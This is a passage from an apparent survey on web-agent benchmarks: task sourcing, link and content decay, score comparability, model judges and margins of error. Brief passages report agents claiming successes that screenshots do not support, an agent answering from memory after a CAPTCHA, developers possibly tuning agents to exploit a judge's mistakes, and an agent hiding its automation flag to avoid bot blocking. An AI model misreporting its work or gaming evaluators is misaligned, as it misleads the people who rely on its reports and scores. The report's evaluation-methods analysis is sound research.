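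Crowdsourcing is the simplest method, although paid workers may supply tasks that nobody needs. ClawBench reduces this risk by asking people about websites they already use. *WebRetriever* (2026) collected tasks from industry experts, managers, data analysts and students for sites in their own fields. It then combined types of request with facts from each field to generate many more, reaching 1,550 tasks on over 800 sites. The types of request in the generated tasks are authentic, but the individual requests may not be. BrowserArena avoids this problem because its users submit the tasks themselves, though people trying out an agent may not ask for the same things as people who depend on one.

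Browsing history records what people did online. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) recruited 248 people in the US and UK and gave them a program that read their Chrome history, grouped it into "journeys" and let them label each one as a task. This produced 2,380 labelled journeys, and filtering for accuracy, feasibility, login requirements and quality left 696.

Most of these journeys were short, so a language model combined related ones into longer tasks. One task in the resulting benchmark is to find a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts, check whether Le Creuset sells a certain pot in light green, and find a video about installing a dishwasher air gap. Each errand is believable, but few people would ask for all three in one message. Only 90 of the 200 final tasks came from journeys. The researchers wrote 30 from their own needs, and a language model generated the other 80, which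 people then reviewed. A model also reworded every task as a conversational request, adding details such as postcodes, price limits and a personal motive. The instructions average 272 words. The best model completed 44.5% of the tasks in April 2026, but the tasks are long, elaborate requests that only partly reflect anyone's browsing.

Browsing history is also limited to what people did themselves, including things they enjoy, such as looking at clothes. Better filtering would not reveal which tasks they would rather delegate or which ones they found too tedious to attempt.

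Questions that people post publicly come closer to reflecting unmet needs. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected user cases from question-and-answer sites such as Quora and Zhihu, social media, technical forums and video platforms. It kept 1,112 cases after discarding questions that a model could answer from knowledge or a simple search, and those that required no tools. Annotators turned these cases into tasks, and made up tasks from their own experience where a category had no user cases. The published set has 374 tasks in 104 scenarios.

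Because most of the original questions were open-ended, the annotators rewrote them to have one short, stable answer. A reviewer sent a task back if more than half of the required abilities and surroundings no longer matched the original, so a task could pass after losing much of what the person had asked. The tasks also skew towards hard problems, because the filtering favours them and people tend to post questions they are stuck on. Human testers solved 69% of the tasks and the best agent, Manus, solved 35%, but these scores are weak evidence of how either would do on everyday tasks.

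### Real demand on invented services

Claw-Eval-Live reverses WebVoyager's combination, with a controlled setting and tasks based on public demand. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval-Live*, started from the 500 most popular entries on ClawHub, a catalogue of downloadable skills for agents. They grouped the skills into workflow patterns, such as coordinating several tools, and the patterns into families. Each family f then received a weight:

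w_f = (sum of r_p over the patterns in f) ÷ (sum of r_p over all patterns)

Here r_p is the popularity of pattern p. If email patterns accounted for 12% of total popularity, the email family would have a weight of 0.12, and the makers would aim to make roughly 12% of the tasks they draft email tasks. They plan to repeat the process every quarter as demand changes, while keeping each published set fixed.

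The first release has 105 tasks. In 87, the agent works with simulated business services such as email, calendars, customer records and a help desk. In the other 18, it repairs files or software in a local workspace. The services record every read and change, so the grader can check whether the agent updated a customer's record or only wrote a convincing report about it. The best of 13 models passed 66.7% of the tasks.

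Li, Tang and colleagues call the downloads a proxy for demand, not a measure of use. Their selection of the final tasks is a larger problem. They chose from 157 working candidates using an optimization that favours tasks on which the pilot models score in the expected order. It requires at least one task from every family but does not preserve the weights, and it excludes any task that all the pilot models passed or all failed. The released mix can therefore differ from the original demand. If much of that demand is for simple jobs, the best model's 66.7% understates how often it would succeed in practice.

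In other benchmarks, both the tasks and the websites are invented. *StressWeb* (2026) first specified tasks with goals such as completing a purchase or scheduling an event, then built websites to support them. The table lists one benchmark for each combination.

| | Tasks sampled from what people do or want | Tasks invented for the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Real setting** | Online-Mind2Web: mostly crowdworkers' tasks, on 136 public websites | WebVoyager: largely model-written tasks, on 15 public websites |
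| **Fabricated setting** | Claw-Eval-Live: workflow types from a popularity ranking, on simulated services | StressWeb: tasks written first, on websites built to fit them |

Benchmarks differ in how much they rely on sampling to choose their tasks. Online-Mind2Web's makers wrote a quarter of its tasks. WebVoyager used a language model to generate tasks from human examples. Claw-Eval-Live samples kinds of work, but its makers write the specific requests.

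### What people automate

Evidence from outside the benchmarks suggests that lookups are a small part of what people build agents for. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform on which users connect language models to other software by linking boxes in a diagram. A language model labelled the main task in each workflow. The researchers checked 200 cases by hand and agreed with the model's label in 192.

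| Main task of the language model | Share of workflows |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 31.1% |
| Extracting information | 18.3% |
| Planning and carrying out several steps | 16.6% |
| Classifying | 9.7% |
| Answering questions | 8.5% |
| Summarizing | 7.0% |
| Analysing data and reporting | 6.7% |

Many of the workflows involve reading, but they usually also send the result somewhere. In 68% of them, the model's output can reach an outside service, such as email, a messaging app or a database, without a person approving it. Only 2.8% include an explicit step for human approval before this happens. One typical workflow checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, sorts new messages into categories and saves a suggested reply as a draft. Nobody types an instruction each time, and there is no single correct reply to store as a reference answer. Claw-Eval-Live's tasks, which use invented mailboxes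 and customer records, are closer to this kind of work than a recipe search on a real website is.

The workflows are still an imperfect sample of what people want done. Tang and colleagues warn that public templates may lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, and that companies keep many of their working automations private. The files show how a workflow was designed but not whether it ever ran, and a template with thousands of users counts the same as one with none. n8n also connects to most services directly, without opening a web page, so its users have little reason to automate errands that need a browser, such as booking a table at a restaurant that takes reservations only on its own site.

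## How quickly do live tasks break?

A task can match exactly what a user wants and still stop working, because benchmark makers don't control live websites. For example, a task to find the price of a double room with free cancellation at a named hotel in Lisbon for the night of 12 March 2027 could fail in five ways.

| Failure | On the hotel task | How it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Dead link | The booking site deletes the hotel's page | Usually an error code |
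| Content drift | The room now costs €140, but the reference answer is still €120 | A normal page |
| Removed feature | The site drops its free-cancellation filter | A normal page without the expected control |
| Expired date | 12 March passes, and the calendar no longer accepts it | A normal page with the date greyed out |
| Blocked access | The site asks the agent to solve a CAPTCHA | A puzzle or a refusal that other visitors may never see |

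Expired dates are the only failure that benchmark makers can predict to the day, and changing the date usually repairs the task. *Back to Basics* (2026), which introduces a web agent, describes moving the dates in 64 WebVoyager tasks forward by three years. Dead links are the easiest failure to count, and researchers have been counting them for at least two decades.

### How quickly pages disappear

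Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) covers a random sample of just under a million pages from Common Crawl, an archive that regularly takes snapshots of the web, with about 90,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023. When the researchers tried to open the pages in October 2023, 25% were gone. About 16% of the sample had disappeared from sites that still worked, and 9% had been on sites that were gone entirely. The loss was 38% for pages from 2013, about 20% for 2021 and 8% for 2023.

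These figures are cautious because Pew Research Center counted a page as lost only if opening it returned one of nine error codes that mean the page or its server no longer exists. It deliberately left out pages whose content had changed and sites that blocked its software. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*, which reanalyses the same data, points out that error codes also miss "soft 404s", error pages that a server labels as normal.

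A common way to express such losses is the half-life, the time it takes for half of a sample to disappear. If a constant share λ disappears each year, the share left after t years is (1 − λ)^t, and the half-life is

ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − λ)

Of Pew's pages from 2021, 20% disappeared within two years, a half-life of 6.2 years. Of its pages from 2013, 38% disappeared within ten years, a half-life of 14.5 years. Pages seem to disappear fastest when they are young, since a constant rate would have given both groups the same half-life. The Internet Archive describes an Old Dominion University study in which about 65% of 27.3 million addresses first archived between 1996 and 2021 were dead by 2023. Most of those losses also came in the first few years.

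Half-lives also depend heavily on the sample. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) cites half-life estimates of about two years for a random web page and four years for addresses cited in computing papers. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* reports a half-life of ten years for addresses cited in a digital-library journal. Social media posts disappear faster. Of the nearly five million tweets that Pew Research Center followed in spring 2023, 18% were no longer public by mid-June.

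Many benchmark tasks start at the home page of a popular site rather than at a randomly sampled page. Such sites rarely vanish, so dead links probably cause only a small share of task failures. Pages that move may cause more. Pew found that 32% of the outside links it followed from news sites redirected to a different address. After a redirect, a benchmark that checks for the original address could fail an agent that reached the right page.

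### How quickly tasks fail

Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, compared tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark of saved pages, with the live websites about a year after the benchmark's release. Xue and colleagues did the same about two years after its release. *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents offline rebuilds of 153 websites, gives failure counts for two live benchmarks. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, analyses the public tasks of WebRetriever after developing an agent for a competition based on it.

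*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) studied tools instead of web pages. Its agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call outside services such as databases and search engines. The researchers repeated the calls from 246 recorded runs on the live services, with no model involved.

| Source | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
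| Pan and colleagues | 780 Mind2Web tasks without specific dates or times | The task no longer works on the live site | 12% |
| Xue and colleagues | 650 random Mind2Web tasks | The task is invalid or its reference path is outdated | 47% |
| *WebHarbor* | WebVoyager tasks | Website changes have made the task outdated | 22% |
| *WebHarbor* | Online-Mind2Web tasks | Bot detection blocks the agent | about 38% |
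| Han | 100 public WebRetriever tasks | The reference answer is outdated or uses another definition | 13% |
| Han | The same 100 tasks | The site is unreachable from Han's network | 16% |
| Kamiński and colleagues | 938 completed calls to 113 servers | The call works but returns something different | 67% |
| Kamiński and colleagues | The same 938 calls | The call fails because the interface changed or stored data vanished | 0.4% |

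The two Mind2Web figures measure losses from different sets of tasks. Pan and colleagues left out every task that mentioned a specific date or time, which removed the tasks most certain to expire. Their figure of 12% a year implies a half-life of about 5.4 years. Xue and colleagues sampled from the whole dataset, and their figure of 47% in two years implies a half-life of about 2.2 years.

Xue and colleagues also counted tasks whose reference path was outdated, meaning the recorded steps no longer matched the site. Such a task may still be possible. One example task from Pan and colleagues is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, which involves opening the page of upcoming films, filtering by genre and sorting the results. If the site moved its genre filter into a new menu, the recorded click would fail, but a user could still find the films.

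Pan and colleagues' maintenance records show that 7 of the 542 tasks in their finished benchmark expired within three months, and that the recorded steps changed for another 11. Counting both groups gives a failure rate about two and a half times as high as counting only the expired tasks. A second year of 12% losses would have brought the expired share of Mind2Web to 23%, so including tasks whose steps had changed could easily account for the rest of the 47%. Changed steps matter for a benchmark that compares the agent's steps with a recording, but a benchmark that judges only the result needs to count only expired tasks.

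WebHarbor's figure of 22% for WebVoyager looks plausible. *Back to Basics* leaves out 107 of the 643 tasks as outdated or impossible to complete from its authors' network. Adding the 64 tasks with new dates brings the total to as many as 171, so between 17% and 27% of the tasks needed attention, though some may have been blocked rather than outdated.

If Han's 13% was all drift, it built up quickly, since WebRetriever came out in July 2026 and Han was entering the competition by the end of August. But some of the 13 answers may have been unsuitable from the start. In one kind of mismatch, the reference answer and the website used different versions of the same measure, such as global warming potential over 100 years and over 20 years. Han describes the counts as approximate, and some tasks may fall into more than one group.

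### Blocked access depends on the visitor

A blocked page, unlike a deleted one, may still open for other visitors, so WebHarbor's 38% is not a property of Online-Mind2Web alone. *Back to Basics* reports removing only 20 tasks, or 7% of the same benchmark, because nine sites blocked its authors' network. Its agent presented itself as ordinary desktop Chrome and hid the flag that marks a browser as automated. The best agents also complete nearly all of the 300 tasks, which they could not do if sites blocked them on more than a third. The maintainers may have replaced some blocked tasks in the meantime, but the way WebHarbor's agents visited the sites probably explains much of the difference.

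Blocking can also get worse after a benchmark's release. Some teams now get blocked on Online-Mind2Web, although it was designed to avoid strongly protected sites. *TimeWarp* (2026), a paper on how well agents cope with website changes, predicts that anti-bot measures will become more restrictive.

Researchers can trigger the blocking themselves. In an early trial, Kamiński and colleagues lost nine of ten recorded Wikipedia runs because they sent requests too quickly. They then arranged their tests so that no server received two requests at once. A team that checks hundreds of tasks in parallel could be blocked the same way and discard tasks that work.

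### Most of the change is silent

The MCP results are the best evidence on which kind of change is most common. Only 33% of the completed calls returned the same result as the recording. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. About four calls (0.4%) broke, apparently all to geography and weather services.

Kamiński and colleagues excluded another 320 calls that failed for unknown reasons, possibly temporary network faults. If all of these failures were permanent, the broken share would be 26%. The researchers say they would need to repeat the calls over several hours to narrow this wide range. Even at 26%, breakage would be less common than drift.

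The test used a strict criterion for unchanged results. If a search service returned the same document with a new timestamp, for example, the call would presumably count as drifted even though the answer was the same. The 67% is therefore an upper limit on the share of completed calls whose useful content changed, and it doesn't translate into a yearly rate of task failure.

The differences between fields are large:

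- developer tools: 90% identical
- finance and markets: 58%
- law and compliance: 26%
- government statistics: 25%
- science and health: 19%

Some of these groups are small, with 29 calls for developer tools and 47 for science and health. Law makes up 46% of all calls, mostly to one publisher's servers for different countries, and the results reproduced perfectly for some servers and almost never for others. A different mix of services would change the averages. The pattern is still plausible, because software tools often return fixed versions of files, while search results and official statistics are updated all the time. On a live benchmark, a model that happened to get mostly developer-tool tasks would meet almost the same conditions as in the recording, unlike a model that got science tasks.

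### What dead tasks do to a score

When dead tasks count as failures, an agent that succeeds on a share s of the valid tasks has an overall success rate of s(1 − d), where d is the share of all tasks that are dead. If 22% of tasks are dead, an agent that succeeds on 80% of valid tasks would score 62.4%, and a perfect agent would score 78%.

The gap between agents also shrinks. A second agent that succeeds on 70% of valid tasks would score 54.6%, so a 10-point difference would become 7.8 points. The better agent would still rank higher as long as the broken tasks were a fair sample. If they were mostly tasks that only the better agent could do, the gap would shrink further.

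Broken tasks can hide real progress over time. If 12% of the remaining tasks break each year, a perfect agent tested two years after a benchmark's release could score at most 77.4%, less than an agent that scored 80% on release day. Anyone who compared the two scores without knowing about the broken tasks would conclude that agents had got worse.

Content drift does more damage than this because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose 13 of 100 reference answers are out of date. Agent A always reads the live page and succeeds on 80% of the 87 valid tasks, but it is marked wrong on all 13 drifted tasks for reporting the current values. Its expected score is 69.6. Agent B succeeds on only 70% of the valid tasks, or 60.9 on average. But if it learned the old values in training and repeats them without checking, it gains up to 13 more passes, for a total of 73.9. It needs to remember only nine of the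 old values to overtake Agent A.

This case is invented, but agents do sometimes answer from memory. Han caught an early version of the WebFovea agent doing this after it hit a CAPTCHA. If the facts have since changed, a test with stale answers gives the agent credit for a remembered answer, while a test with current answers would usually mark it wrong.

Drift is also harder to notice than a dead link, which produces an error and makes every agent that needs the page fail in the same place. A maintainer who looks at those runs can quickly find the cause. After drift, the agent's run looks normal and ends with a reasonable answer that doesn't match the reference. Someone has to open the page and check the value to tell whether the agent or the benchmark is wrong.

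Tasks without a fixed answer break less easily. Allrecipes can add and delete recipes without breaking WebVoyager's lasagna task, as long as a suitable recipe remains. The task could still become easier or harder without anyone noticing.

### How makers find broken tasks

Pan and colleagues find failures by replaying recorded steps. When a person first performs a task, the software records each action, the page element involved, any text entered and the position on the screen. A program later repeats these steps on a schedule and reports any that no longer work, and a person checks the results. Where possible, the benchmark checks the page's URL instead of individual buttons, because a new layout often leaves the URL unchanged.

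Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTrail*, extend this method to a benchmark of 2,524 requests on 317 live websites. The requests are deliberately incomplete, such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy", and the agent has to work out the rest from the user's browsing history. Before each round of testing, the makers check every request:

1. A program replays the recorded browsing sessions behind the request, without using a language model. The request stays if at least three replays reach the pages where the recordings ended.
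2. If fewer than three succeed, a language model receives a complete version of the request, including the exact target, and tries it on the live site. The request stays if the model shows that the task is still possible.
3. If the model fails as well, the makers try to revive the request by changing only the target. For example, they might keep the user's preference for mystery novels but choose a book that the site still lists.
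4. They exclude requests that they cannot revive, and periodically publish a dated version of the benchmark with a list of the exclusions.

The makers run the cheap replay first and pay for a model only when something seems to have changed. A replay confirms only that a page can be reached. This is enough for PersonaTrail, where the goal is to reach the right page, but it would miss the Lisbon hotel's new price. The three-replay rule may also have a gap, because the sessions behind a request lead to different items. Three replays could succeed even if the one book the user asked about is gone.

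The model check has its own bias. If a website changes so much that the checking model can no longer do the task, the benchmark may drop a request that a better agent could handle. Dropping these requests would make the benchmark easier even as websites became harder for agents to use. One of the suggested checking models, Qwen3.6-27B, is also a model that Yang and colleagues test. The bias is probably modest, because the checking model receives the exact target and the tested agents do not.

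People, too, mistake difficult tasks for impossible ones. Browser Use's developers excluded 55 WebVoyager tasks as impossible, but Akkil and colleagues found that many of them were only difficult.

Comparing the returned content, as Kamiński and colleagues do, catches drift that a replay would miss. But someone then has to decide which changes matter, and there are many to review, since two thirds of their completed calls returned something new. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a way to divide this work for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use a computer's command line. An AI agent gathers the task files, records of earlier runs and user reports, and people decide whether to repair or retire the task. The process found issues in roughly a third of the benchmark. That total includes faults in the set-up and tests that didn't match the instructions, as well as changes in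 outside software and websites, so it isn't a decay rate.

### Hand checks, old versions and evidence

In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) try to avoid decay when choosing tasks. Their benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which an agent researches a subject on the live web and produces a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. They aim for tasks that rely on lasting information available from several sites, so that losing one page matters little. This works for a school presentation on the history of video games, but it would rule out the hotel task.

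The grading programs still depend on some individual pages, through a list of 23 addresses and 20 tasks with data taken from websites. Gill and colleagues have promised to check these by hand regularly. They also plan to run automatic checks, which will replace the manual ones once the two consistently agree. If a change makes a task much harder or impossible, they will update the task or replace it with one of similar complexity and scope.

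Each change will produce a new version of KNOWS, and the old versions will remain available. Readers can then find out which tasks and grading rules produced an old score. The old versions don't preserve the websites, though, so nobody can repeat the old test under its original conditions.

Han suggests storing a timestamped screenshot with every reference answer. One WebRetriever task asks for Bolivia's 2024 score for "Group Grievance" in the Fragile States Index, a number that appears only when the agent moves the pointer over a chart. A screenshot would show what the annotator saw and when. If a later agent reported a different number, a maintainer could compare the screenshot with the agent's screen and see whether the site had revised its data, the annotator had chosen another measure, or the agent had misread the chart.

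Without a screenshot, the maintainer would have to rely on a web archive having saved the page. The Internet Archive had copies of only about half of the dead pages in Pew's general sample, and a saved page may not reproduce a chart that loads its data separately. A screenshot is easy to take during annotation, and it usually can't be taken later. It does not keep the task valid, so someone still has to write a new answer.

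### The cost of upkeep

Pan and colleagues repaired or removed 18 tasks in three months, and each took about half as much human work as annotating a new task. At that pace, a year's upkeep would cover 72 tasks and take as much work as annotating 36 new ones, or about 7% of the work that went into the original 542. A funded team can manage this, but the upkeep has to continue indefinitely and earns less credit than a new benchmark. Akkil and colleagues note that WebVoyager's creators have not actively maintained it, even though developers still use it to advertise their agents.

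Complex tasks take more work to replace. Gill and colleagues estimate that each KNOWS task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work to create. If 12% of the 110 tasks needed replacing every year, creating 13 new ones would take roughly 120 to 230 hours. KNOWS should lose fewer tasks because its makers avoided information that goes out of date, but a benchmark of equally complex shopping or travel tasks might lose more.

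Controlled copies still take labour, but more of it comes up front. WebHarbor needed 57 contributors and about five months to rebuild its 153 websites with the help of AI coding agents. Each site went through two or three rounds of human review of one to two hours each, or roughly 300 to 900 hours in total. The finished copies don't break the way live tasks do, but they gradually stop resembling the originals unless someone updates them.

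### Remove or replace?

Akkil and colleagues recommend formally removing a task once it becomes impossible and recalculating every earlier score without it. Suppose an agent passed 240 of 300 tasks, or 80%. If the benchmark's makers later remove 30 tasks, 20 of which the agent had passed, its new score is 220 out of 270, or 81.5%. This method scores old and new agents on the same tasks, but it works only if developers publish results for each task, not just the total.

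Removing broken tasks also makes the benchmark smaller and its results less precise. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, the standard error of the score is about 2.3 percentage points with 300 tasks and 3.3 with 150. A benchmark that lost 12% of its remaining tasks each year would shrink by half in a little over five years.

Replacing dead tasks keeps a benchmark the same size but makes its scores harder to compare. Xue and colleagues have promised to replace dead Online-Mind2Web tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. They measure difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, with up to 5 counting as easy, 6 to 10 as medium and 11 or more as hard. This measure is simple to apply, but people and agents find different things difficult. A date box takes a person one or two steps but can hold up an agent for much longer, as happened on the insurance site Insurify. Two tasks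 with the same number of steps may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

A new task can be as difficult as the one it replaces and still represent a different kind of use. If a travel site blocks agents and the makers replace its flight search with an equally long search on a museum's website, the average score may stay the same even though the benchmark now tests less travel booking. Makers can choose new tasks only from sites that work and admit their agents, so repeated replacement will tend to favour stable and open websites. If 12% of tasks were replaced each year, almost half of the original set would be gone after five years.

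Benchmark makers could limit this by replacing each lost task with a similar one, such as a task on another airline's site, and publishing how many tasks of each kind they had lost. They could also run the same agent on the old and new tasks while both still work. There is time for this comparison when a task's dates are about to expire or a site's closure is planned. To make it after a sudden block or a deleted feature, they would need spare tasks that they had already tested alongside the originals.

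## Can two live-web scores be compared?

OpenAI reported in January 2025 that its web agent Operator completed 87% of WebVoyager's tasks. Akkil and colleagues later measured Operator at 68.6% on their revised version of the benchmark. Microsoft's *Fara-7B* (2025) reports a WebVoyager score of 70.9% for computer-use-preview, a version of Operator's model offered to developers. Scores can differ this much even when no one has made a mistake, because two teams running the same live benchmark may encounter different websites, set different tasks and count successes differently.

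### How two runs come to differ

Websites can vary with who is visiting and from where. Akkil and colleagues point out that ESPN may show or hide ice hockey on its home page depending on the visitor's location, and that some regions require cookie banners. Only three of the 11 published WebVoyager results they compared list a country, with two from India and one from the United States. A shop may also show a saved address to a customer with an account but a registration form to a new customer.

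Companies also run A/B tests, in which they show randomly chosen visitors different versions of a page. Two agents that open the same address at the same moment can get different checkout pages, and researchers usually can't tell. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) lists A/B tests, redesigns, data changes and network faults among the reasons that results on live services drift.

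Testers handle interrupted runs differently. The developers of the agents Wilbur and Agent-E counted a CAPTCHA as a failed task. The *Fara-7B* team restarted a run up to five times if a browser error stopped it, but never repeated a run that finished with a wrong result. Suppose an agent completes 80% of tasks when nothing interrupts it, and random errors interrupt 10% of attempts. It would score 72% with one attempt per task and almost exactly 80% with up to five retries. Retries make sense for comparing models, but someone who wants to know how often an agent works on the first attempt needs the lower figure.

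Step limits also vary. Xue and colleagues tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, stopping three open-source agents after 25 steps and Claude Computer Use 3.7 after 50. They mention no limit for Operator, which they ran through OpenAI's web page. It spent up to 44 minutes on a task, and on the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person. At that rate, an agent with a 25-step limit would run out of steps on a task that takes a person ten. Some of Operator's lead over the open-source agents may therefore come from being able to take more steps.

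### What the WebVoyager audit found

Akkil and colleagues audited WebVoyager by having two annotators independently check all 643 tasks and by comparing how other developers had run the benchmark. They found 11 shortcomings, five in the tasks and six in how people run and score them.

| Shortcoming | Example | Remedy in Emergence WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| No required website | An agent that gets stuck on one recipe site can try another | The task names the site |
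| Ambiguous wording | "Book" a hotel near the Louvre, when the task is only to find one | Clearer verbs |
| Fixed dates | Over 75 tasks, many now in the past | Dates relative to the day of the test |
| Dependence on the time of day | Find locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now" | "Open at 10.00AM" |
| Easy tasks | About 15% need only memory or a simple search | Harder replacements |
| Unreported location | ESPN's different home pages | A US internet address |
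| No policy on CAPTCHAs and outages | Some teams count them as failures, others don't say | A person may solve the CAPTCHA, and testers may retry after outside faults |
| Different ways of judging | People, models or a mixture | People judge every run |
| Subjective success | Whether starting a search for preprints is enough | Written criteria for each task |
| Inconsistent edits and exclusions | One team drops a task that another keeps | Formal removal, with old scores recalculated |
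| Thin reporting | Only a success rate | Completion times and videos |

The revised benchmark has 535 tasks, 35 for each of 14 websites and 45 for search engines. Two reviewers agreed on 95.9% of verdicts, so the written criteria seem to leave little room for interpretation.

A hotel task shows how the relative dates work:

- **Original:** search for a hotel in Bali with free WiFi and air conditioning from 1 to 4 January 2024
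- **Template:** on Booking.com, find a hotel in Bali with free WiFi and air conditioning from [today + 20 days] to [today + 24 days]
- **Task produced on 30 April 2025:** the same request, for 20 to 24 May 2025

A script fills in the dates just before the test. This keeps the task possible and the dates about equally far ahead, which matters because many calendars make the agent click forward month by month. Other teams chose for themselves how far ahead to set the dates. *Agent-E* added eight months to the original dates, while *Fara-7B*, which ran its tests in October and November 2025, moved the Bali stay to January 2026. The template can't correct for seasonal differences in hotel availability, and in this case the template also made the stay one night longer.

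Exclusions are harder to standardize, because every team has a reason to drop tasks that its agent fails. Browser Use's developers dropped 55 tasks they called "impossible", and Skyvern's developers made tasks easier. Skyvern's agent had to find a chocolate chip cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five, so it didn't have to go through several more pages of search results. The published scores below are therefore not a ranking.

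| Agent | Tasks | Who judged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 586 | A model, with people rechecking runs it didn't pass | 89.1% |
| Operator | Unknown number removed | Not stated | 87% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635, some reworded | A model | 85.8% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown number removed | Three people per task | 83.5% |
| Convergence | 640 | A model, with people checking every run | 82% |
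| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |

*Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* (Zunic) reports a score of 89.1% on 586 tasks, or about 522 successes. The agent's score on all 643 tasks could be anywhere from 81%, if it failed all 57 missing tasks, to 90%, if it passed them all, and only running those tasks would narrow the range.

Rechecking only the runs that the judge did not pass biases the score upward. Suppose an agent really completes 70 of 100 tasks, and the judge is wrong about 15% of both the successes and the failures. On average, the judge would pass 59.5 real successes and 4.5 failures, for a score of 64%. People who review the rejected runs restore the 10.5 missing successes but never see the 4.5 mistaken passes, so the score rises to 74.5%.

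### Why Operator scored lower

Operator scored 68.6% on Emergence WebVoyager, but its results varied widely between websites. It completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. Its runs took between 29 seconds and almost 23 minutes.

Akkil and colleagues changed both the tasks and the rules, so their test was not a pure replication of OpenAI's. A rough calculation suggests that the harder tasks explain only part of the 18-point drop. If Operator had passed all of the easy tasks, which made up 15% of the original set, it would have scored (87 − 15) ÷ 85, or 84.7%, on the rest. About a tenth of the revised tasks require deeper reasoning, longer navigation or dealing with changing content. Even if Operator had failed all of these, its score would have fallen only to about 76%. The remaining 7 or 8 points would have to come from other causes, such as the ban on using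 other websites, stricter judging, changes in the sites, or the tasks that OpenAI had left out.

The 70.9% in *Fara-7B* also suggests that the model can score far below 87% without the rewritten tasks. The Microsoft team removed about 48 impossible tasks, updated the dates in another 50 and kept WebVoyager's own model judge. But it ran computer-use-preview in its own test software. OpenAI ran the benchmark in Operator's browser because the model navigates with the visible search bar and the back and forward buttons (*CUA eval extra information*, 2025). The model could have failed some tasks in Microsoft's setup because the browser was unfamiliar.

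Developers still compare such scores directly. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) conclude that their largest model, which scored 89.3%, is better than Operator, whose published score is 87.0%. They averaged three runs on refreshed tasks and clearly marked Operator's score as taken from its developer. But a 2.3-point lead is meaningless when a change of tester can move Operator's score by 16 to 18 points. Their model may well be better, but only testing both agents under the same conditions could show it.

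### Judging without a reference answer

Many live tasks have no stored answer, and because human judges are slow and expensive, most developers use a model judge. Xue and colleagues' WebJudge works in three steps:

1. A model reads only the task and lists its key points. For the cheapest hotel in Lisbon with a pool, these would be the city, the pool and sorting by lowest price.
2. The model describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
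3. The model receives the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and a list of the agent's actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

WebJudge evaluates selected screenshots, which addresses weaknesses in two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge uses every screenshot, which can be too many for the model to handle, while another uses only the last one and misses what happened before. WebJudge also ignores the agent's final answer because agents sometimes claim successes that the screenshots don't support. As a result, it can't detect when an agent opens the right page but reports the wrong price.

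Xue and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human verdicts on runs by six agents. WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs when it used OpenAI's o4-mini model, while the earlier judges agreed on between 67% and 80%. The agents' success rates as scored by WebJudge differed from the human-scored rates by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

The errors behind that average differ from agent to agent. Human judges gave Operator 61.3% and Claude Computer Use 3.7 56.3%, a gap of 5 points. WebJudge gave them 58.3% and 47.3%, a gap of 11 points. The scores also depend on which model WebJudge uses. Browser Use scored 40.1% with GPT-4o as the judge model and 26.0% with o4-mini, against 30.0% from human judges. Judging the same runs three times changed the scores little, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 points, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

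WebJudge did much worse in a later test. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had outside annotators judge 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. WebJudge agreed with the annotators on only 64% of the runs and passed 40% of those they had failed. These rates imply that the annotators passed about 17 runs and WebJudge about 51. Because the agent mostly failed, there were many more bad runs that WebJudge could wrongly pass than good ones it could wrongly reject. The annotators may also have applied a different standard than Xue and colleagues did.

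Rosset and colleagues' own judge, the Universal Verifier, agreed with the annotators on 88% of the same runs. A judge that failed every run would have agreed on 84%, so their better evidence is that the Universal Verifier passed only 8% of the runs the annotators had failed and about 70% of the runs they had passed.

The choice of judge can change a score more than the choice of agent. Rosset and colleagues scored the same WebVoyager runs by a GPT-5-based agent with two judges. WebVoyager's own judge gave 90.6%, and the Universal Verifier gave 71.0%. The Universal Verifier seems to be too strict on WebVoyager, perhaps by more than the original judge is too lenient. It gave Fara-7B 37.9%, while WebVoyager's judge had given that agent 73.5%. When Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents, had people judge a separate set of Fara-7B runs, they gave 62%.

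Developers can also tune an agent to a judge. Browser Use now reports results on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks and publishes the code for rerunning them. But it scores the runs with its own judge, which also guides the automated process that improves the agent. The company aligned the judge with human verdicts and checks the agent on tasks that the process hasn't seen. Those checks show whether the agent has memorized old tasks, but only people or an independent judge could determine whether it has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

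### How much of a difference is chance?

Even with perfect judging, a limited number of tasks leaves a score uncertain. For a success rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The best result in the original ClawBench paper was 33.3% on 153 tasks. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.333 × 0.667 ÷ 153), or about 7.5 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 26% to 41%. This calculation assumes the tasks are a random sample of similar tasks and does not account for changes in the websites.

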